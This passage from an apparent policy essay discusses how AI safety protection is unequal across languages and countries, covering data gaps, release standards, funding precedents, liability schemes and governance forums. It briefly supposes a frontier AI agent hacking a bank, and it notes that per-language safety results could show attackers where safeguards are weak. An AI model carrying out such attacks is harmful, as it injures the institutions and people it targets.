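Larger samples do not help if some groups' harms go unrecorded. In case (i), suppose the authorities record 90% of serious harms in A but only 30% in B. The recorded rates are then 0.9 × 20 = 18 and 0.3 × 60 = 18, so the two groups look equally safe. If B's authorities improve and record 60%, B's recorded rate doubles to 36, although its members are in no more danger than before. The error can be very large, as it was with official COVID-19 deaths in low-income countries. For AI-assisted fraud, surveying a random sample of people about their losses would catch many cases that victims never report.

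Missing personal details can have a similar effect. In the formaldehyde study, the million people whose income was unknown had a higher average cancer risk than people below the poverty line. Comparing only rich and poor people would have left out the group with the highest average risk.

Collecting those details also raises privacy problems. To compare users by income, race or disability, a developer would have to ask for sensitive information or guess it from their conversations. Researchers can compare languages without collecting personal information, because they write the test requests themselves. Incident records are harder to make anonymous, since a report of one AI-assisted attack on a clinic in a small language community may be enough to identify the clinic and even its patients.

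Statistical agencies often withhold counts below some minimum, such as ten, but this leaves out the smallest groups and may not protect their privacy. If A and B are the only groups, and a regulator publishes a total of 243 incidents and 240 for group A, anyone can work out that B had three. The regulator can combine several years or neighbouring communities until the numbers are large enough to publish, though combining communities may again hide a gap that affects only one of them.

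## What could make protection more equal, and at what cost?

The mildest remedy is to make developers publish safety results for each group. This would reveal gaps in protection but would not oblige anyone to close them. Some leading companies took a small step in this direction at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records a session there in which Abhishek Singh, of the Indian government's AI programme, described the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments. The companies agreed to share data on how people use their models and to work on benchmarks in many languages. But these benchmarks measure performance rather than safety, and a model that writes Hausa well can still recommend a toxic product to a Hausa speaker.

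### Results for each group and a floor before release

In July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for frontier AI models and common methods of evaluating their risks, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. These measures would not by themselves require results for each group, but a shared method would let a regulator compare a model's safeguards in Swahili and English. A November brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI recommends that countries test models in their own languages, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports.

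Publishing safety results for each language could make everyone less safe, because attackers would learn which languages to use to get a model's help with a biological weapon. Developers could give those results to a regulator first and publish them after fixing the model, as security researchers often do with software flaws. Publishing results on medical advice or self-harm carries much less of this danger, because failures there mostly endanger the users themselves.

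A stricter rule would forbid a release until the model's safeguards met a minimum standard for every group. Guterres has proposed something similar for children. His AI Child Safety Pledge would require child-specific safety tests and independent oversight before a company deploys any system that children can access. He cites the precedent of medicine, which regulators keep from children until it has been shown to be safe.

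A developer could meet a minimum standard for safeguards in Yoruba by refusing nearly every request in the language, or by withdrawing the service from Nigeria. Users might then turn to a less safe model. *Closing the AI equity gap* (2025), from the UN's development agency, describes how online platforms' safety rules already shut people out. For example, if a payment company classes a region as high-risk, it may hold a seller's money for so long that she cannot pay her rent. A minimum standard for safeguards would therefore also need to limit how often models refuse harmless requests.

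The standard could also delay protection for everyone else. In case (i) of the two-group example, the safety measures prevent 760 serious harms a year in a population of a million, 720 of them in group A and 40 in group B. Suppose a rule makes the developer delay the measures for a year, until it can bring B's rate down to A's 20 per 100,000. An extra 760 people suffer serious harm during that year, and from then on the improved measures prevent 40 more harms a year in B than the original ones would have. At that rate, it takes one year to offset the extra harms in B and 19 years to offset those in the whole population.

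A deadline would avoid most of this conflict. The developer could introduce its measures at once and pay a rising fine until it closed the gap. A would get its protection immediately. B would get part of its protection now and, if the fine was large enough to make the developer close the gap, the rest a year later. The case for waiting is stronger when the rule delays a dangerous new model instead of a safety measure, because people who don't need the model for defence are no less safe while they wait.

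### Wider access to defensive tools

Anthropic already publishes its criteria for access to its strongest models for cyber-defence, but an applicant might still want to know who else could review a refusal. Many governments have the same worry about restrictions on AI in general. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, who took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." An independent body could hear appeals and reserve some access for public hospitals, charities and small utilities.

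The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) proposes licensing AI models in ways that have helped bring life-saving drugs to more people, with safeguards against misuse. In medicine, these include patent pools, which let manufacturers license many patents together, and licences with different terms for different countries. But the comparison is imperfect because stolen access to AI can be more useful for attacking others than stolen drugs are. For example, an account stolen from a clinic in a cyber-defence programme could help a criminal attack other clinics.

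An example with invented numbers shows how this danger might compare with the benefit. Suppose a developer admits 1,000 clinics, and the tool prevents an average of 0.02 successful attacks a year at each, or 20 in total. If each clinic's account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a year, the developer should expect one theft a year. The programme then does more harm than good if a thief can carry out more than 20 successful attacks before the developer closes the account.

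Now suppose that ten security companies each use the tool on behalf of 100 clinics, with the same benefit to the clinics and the same chance of theft per account. The expected number of thefts falls to 0.01 a year, and a thief would have to carry out more than 2,000 attacks to cancel the benefit. Large security companies may attract more skilled thieves, but they can usually guard an account better than a clinic with one technician.

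Helping with repairs spreads dangerous capability even less. Maintainers of open-source software already receive reports of flaws faster than they fix them, so paying them may protect more people than inviting more organisations to look for flaws. The money would also have to cover installation, because a published repair can reveal the flaw to attackers and endanger anyone who installs it late.

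Some governments also want the power to refuse access. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed in November 2026 that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, according to allAfrica. This could help contain a malfunctioning AI agent. But if hospitals relied on the same models for defence, the government would have to be sure the hospitals could manage without them.

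### The ozone fund as a precedent

The best-known example of richer countries paying for others to join a common safety measure is the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 13 July 2026* (2026) explains that the fund helps developing countries carry out the agreed phase-outs of harmful chemicals. Every three years, a panel of technical and economic experts estimates how much money those countries will need to comply, and the parties then agree on a budget. The NDC Partnership notes that rich countries' contributions follow the UN's scale of assessment, so a formula sets each country's share.

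| Period | Fund's budget |
|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | $160 million |
| 1994–1996 | $510 million |
| 2003–2005 | $573 million |
| 2012–2014 | $450 million |
| 2021–2023 | $540 million |
| 2024–2026 | Just under $1 billion |
| 2027–2029 | $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion (estimated need) |

The figures up to 2023 come from the Multilateral Fund and are not adjusted for inflation. IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* describes the 2024–2026 budget as the largest yet, with a significant part going to limiting global warming. The estimate for the next period comes from an Ozone Secretariat paper, and the parties scheduled negotiations on it for November 2026.

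According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, the Fund has given $4.5 billion in grants and approved 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries, or about $425,000 a project. Its record shows that governments can pay for other countries' compliance for more than 30 years and raise the budget when the treaty's aims grow. But these totals don't measure how much of the phase-out would have happened without the money.

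At the Indian summit, Guterres called for a $3 billion AI fund to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power, as UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports. This is almost 19 times the ozone fund's first three-year budget, but less than 1% of the nearly half a trillion dollars that, by his figures, private investors put into AI infrastructure in 2025. The fund was still a proposal in November.

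The proposed AI fund differs from the ozone fund in two ways that matter for protection. First, the UN has studied mainly voluntary ways to pay for it. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes these options, which aim to bring every country up to a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". Voluntary money can stop when a government changes or a company has a bad year. Second, the AI fund would pay mainly for the means to build and use AI, whereas the ozone fund pays for compliance with a safety rule. A country could receive computing power and still have hospitals that run unsupported software.

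A closer equivalent would be a fund that pays the extra cost of meeting a specific safety standard. It could cover secure storage for dangerous models, screening of DNA orders, or safety data in neglected languages. Rich countries would have a selfish reason to pay for the first two, which are close to weakest-link problems. But safety data on self-harm in Hausa, for example, would mainly protect Hausa speakers, so paying for language data would depend on generosity or a sense of duty.

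Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that such spending would also help poorer countries develop. They cite a 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies that cost about 2.4% of the country's yearly output, and an estimate that cybercrime cost African countries 10% of their output in 2021, "or $4.12 billion". The two African figures can't both be right, since $4.12 billion was well under 1% of the continent's output. The Costa Rican example still shows that one attack can cost a small country a great deal.

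Wiaterek and colleagues cite the Philippines, which spent more than $2 billion on the Bataan nuclear plant that never operated. They blame failures of this kind on neglect of local risks and limited engineering capacity. They prefer the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which builds safety standards into its help with training and infrastructure. An AI fund could make the same mistake if it bought defensive tools for clinics that had nobody to run them.

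The effect on total safety depends on where the money comes from. If donors add new money, nobody loses protection. If they take it from measures that would have protected group A, total harm falls only if the money lowers B's rate by more than nine points for every point it would have lowered A's, because A is nine times as large. This is possible where B has hardly any defences and the first improvements are cheap.

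### Who gets a say

Money from abroad may go to the wrong problems if the people it is meant to protect don't help choose which problems to work on. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example at the Indian summit session. A pregnant woman whose waters have broken may need urgent care, but the phrase for this in some local languages literally means "thrown away water", and an AI model could miss the emergency. Testers who only translated English questions might never discover this problem.

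The session launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which brings together research and civil society organisations from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab, whose director, Urvashi Aneja, presented five projects for the following year:

- benchmarks for AI in many languages
- a classification of harms related to gender, as a basis for reporting incidents
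- guidelines for governments that buy AI
- better methods of evaluation, starting with effects on jobs
- tests of whether AI tools for health information work for doctors

At its launch, the network had plans and partners but no results. Its task is also very large. Chenai Chair, director of the Masakhane African Language Hub, told the session that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that her organisation works on 50. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how anyone could sustain careful, community-led tests across thousands of languages. The guidelines for buyers may be the network's quickest way to influence developers, since a health ministry can refuse to buy a model that fails in its patients' language.

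The international network of government AI safety institutes, which began in 2024, has more technical resources. Its members have jointly tested models in several languages, including Swahili. But Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said at the session that Kenya was the only member from the Global South. Aneja thought many poorer countries were unlikely to have their own institutes soon. A place in a shared testing programme may help them more than advice to set up an institute.

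The United Nations has the widest membership. In February 2026, its General Assembly approved the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (South Centre, 2026). The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July and plans a full one for 2027 (United Nations, 2026). According to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026), the panel found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took no part in the main discussions on governing AI, and that poorer countries are more exposed to misuse because they have less capacity to deal with it. The panel's mandate allows it to assess evidence but not to prescribe policy.

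Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. More than 20 governments had nominated centres for a UN-supported network that will share knowledge about building AI capacity. The dialogue has widened participation but has not yet produced binding rules. It will meet again in New York in May 2027.

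On 23 November 2026, Guterres went further at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. He asked governments to spend no more than a year developing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and support so that every country could apply them. Participants also proposed regional pools of the specialised chips that run AI models. Guterres repeated his call at the UN Security Council the next day and added that accountability must extend to the companies that build AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

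The call does not bind any government, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. American opposition is a larger obstacle. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who told the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Not all poorer countries want stricter rules either. Jahangir and Hendrix report that Nigeria's vice-president said his country refused to surrender its technological future "to paranoia", and that Argentina's president opposed regulating AI in advance.

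### Who pays when prevention fails

Mottley agreed at Bridgetown that a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. But if the harm is large enough, the company may be unable to pay. Victims then go without full compensation, and the company has too little reason to prevent damage beyond what it could afford.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that other frontier developers should cover the rest. If a catastrophe causes damage D and the responsible company can pay only W, each of the others would pay

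(D − W) × rᵢ / R,

where rᵢ is that company's riskiness and R is the total for all the companies that have to contribute. A regulator might estimate riskiness from a company's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Suppose the damage is $50 billion and the responsible company can pay $10 billion. Three other companies with risk scores of 5, 3 and 2 would share the remaining $40 billion by paying $20 billion, $12 billion and $8 billion. Without the scheme, the victims would receive 20 cents for every dollar they lost.

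Friedman bases his proposal on the American system of state insurance guaranty associations, in which insurers cover claims that a bankrupt member can't pay. He expects shared liability to make AI companies watch one another and share safety methods, because one company's failure would cost them all. The danger is that a company will take more risks if others have to pay for them. Friedman would reduce it by making the responsible company pay everything it can first. If paying that much might destroy a company whose safety work the public needs, a regulator could instead treat the other companies' payments as a loan.

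Some losses would be too large for even the whole industry to cover. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. The scheme also applies only to catastrophes, so it would not help a clinic that lost $50,000 to an AI-assisted attack. And it depends on a court finding the first company liable, which would be difficult if a criminal had misused its model.

Friedman does not discuss victims in other countries. They would need a court willing to hear the case, a law that made the developer liable, and a way to collect the money. They can fail to get even the first. After gas from a factory owned by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, an American court sent the victims' claims against Union Carbide back to India, where the company later settled for $470 million. Legislators could avoid this with a law that lets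 foreign victims sue in the developer's home courts.

AI developers could also pay into an international fund for victims, similar to the existing funds for oil spills. Those funds collect money from companies and other bodies that receive oil by sea, and pay victims in member countries when the shipowner's liability doesn't cover the damage. Governments would still have to decide how to value losses. If the AI fund measured a death by lost earnings, a family in Malawi would receive far less than a family in Canada, and developers would have less reason to prevent deaths in Malawi.

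People also need redress when a safeguard wrongly blocks them. UNDP notes that many online platforms let users appeal a suspension, although sometimes only in English, while AI services have no equivalent way to appeal an answer. A local appeals process would cost far less than a catastrophe fund. Developers could also use the complaints to find where their filters refuse harmless requests, as long as staff checked for attempts to weaken safeguards against real dangers.

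### When sharing creates dependence

Even generous help may leave its recipients less able to protect themselves. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that efforts to share AI's benefits are likely to reinforce the power of the United States and China. They compare these efforts to foreign aid, which a donor can use to win allies. Poorer countries may have to choose one of the two as their supplier, and later accept its terms because their hospitals and banks already depend on its models.

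Wiaterek and Snoeij draw historical examples from health and space. Many countries have provided genetic material to researchers in rich countries, but they report that these countries usually failed to get the resulting benefits, such as pandemic products. Rich countries also received COVID-19 vaccines long before poor ones did. The UN called for space to be explored for the benefit of all humankind, but most poorer countries still fell behind. These cases show that a promise to share can fail, but they don't prove that the recipients would have been better off without it.

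Dependence is more dangerous with some kinds of help than others. A company can cut off access to its AI service overnight, as happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026, but it can't take back a repair that a ministry has installed, a public collection of safety tests in Swahili, or an engineer's skills. Recipients also keep open-weight models, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative recommends for shared public infrastructure, although criminals can download them too.

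Bargaining power could make the terms fairer. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India, which they describe as OpenAI's second-largest market, might demand access to frontier models and the means to develop them locally. Barbados alone has much less leverage. Mottley wants the ability to shut off a model to be "a condition of the sale", and a developer would find that condition harder to ignore if a group of Caribbean countries set it together.

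### Does fairness have to wait, or safety?

Demands for equal treatment could delay urgent measures. An agreement that nearly 200 governments must accept, with money and technology for the poorer ones, could take many years. The Center on International Cooperation contrasts the UN's new processes with a narrow American–Chinese deal on AI incidents and with coalitions of like-minded states. If two governments can reduce the danger of an AI-caused war now, it would be a mistake to make them wait until every country agrees on a capacity fund.

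But leaving poorer countries out can also slow progress on safety. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026) reports that Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in creating. A government that sees a rule as someone else's may not enforce it, which is dangerous when one unguarded laboratory or data centre can put everyone at risk. A small group of countries could start at once, let others join on equal terms, and set a date by which help for poorer members must begin.

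Several measures can raise the lowest level of protection without making anyone less safe, and they don't have to wait for a treaty:

- Developers can train and test safeguards in neglected languages, as Neuwinger and colleagues did, if they check before release that the model has not become less useful, or less safe in English.
- Donors can pay maintainers to repair widely used software and technicians to install the repairs in small organisations.
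- Vetted security companies can use powerful models on behalf of clinics that could not guard an account themselves.
- Local researchers can write tests that reveal dangers a translator would miss, and give the most sensitive results to developers before publishing them.

All four need new money every year, because software, models and attackers keep changing. Without it, they will take protection from someone else. CEPA's *AI has a language problem* says the market has not produced the necessary investment in languages such as Swahili and Burmese. UNDP's *Building Safer AI for All Languages* reports that using AI in such languages can cost up to five times as much as equivalent use in English. A developer that charges by the amount of text its model processes may therefore charge these users more, even though the service protects them less.
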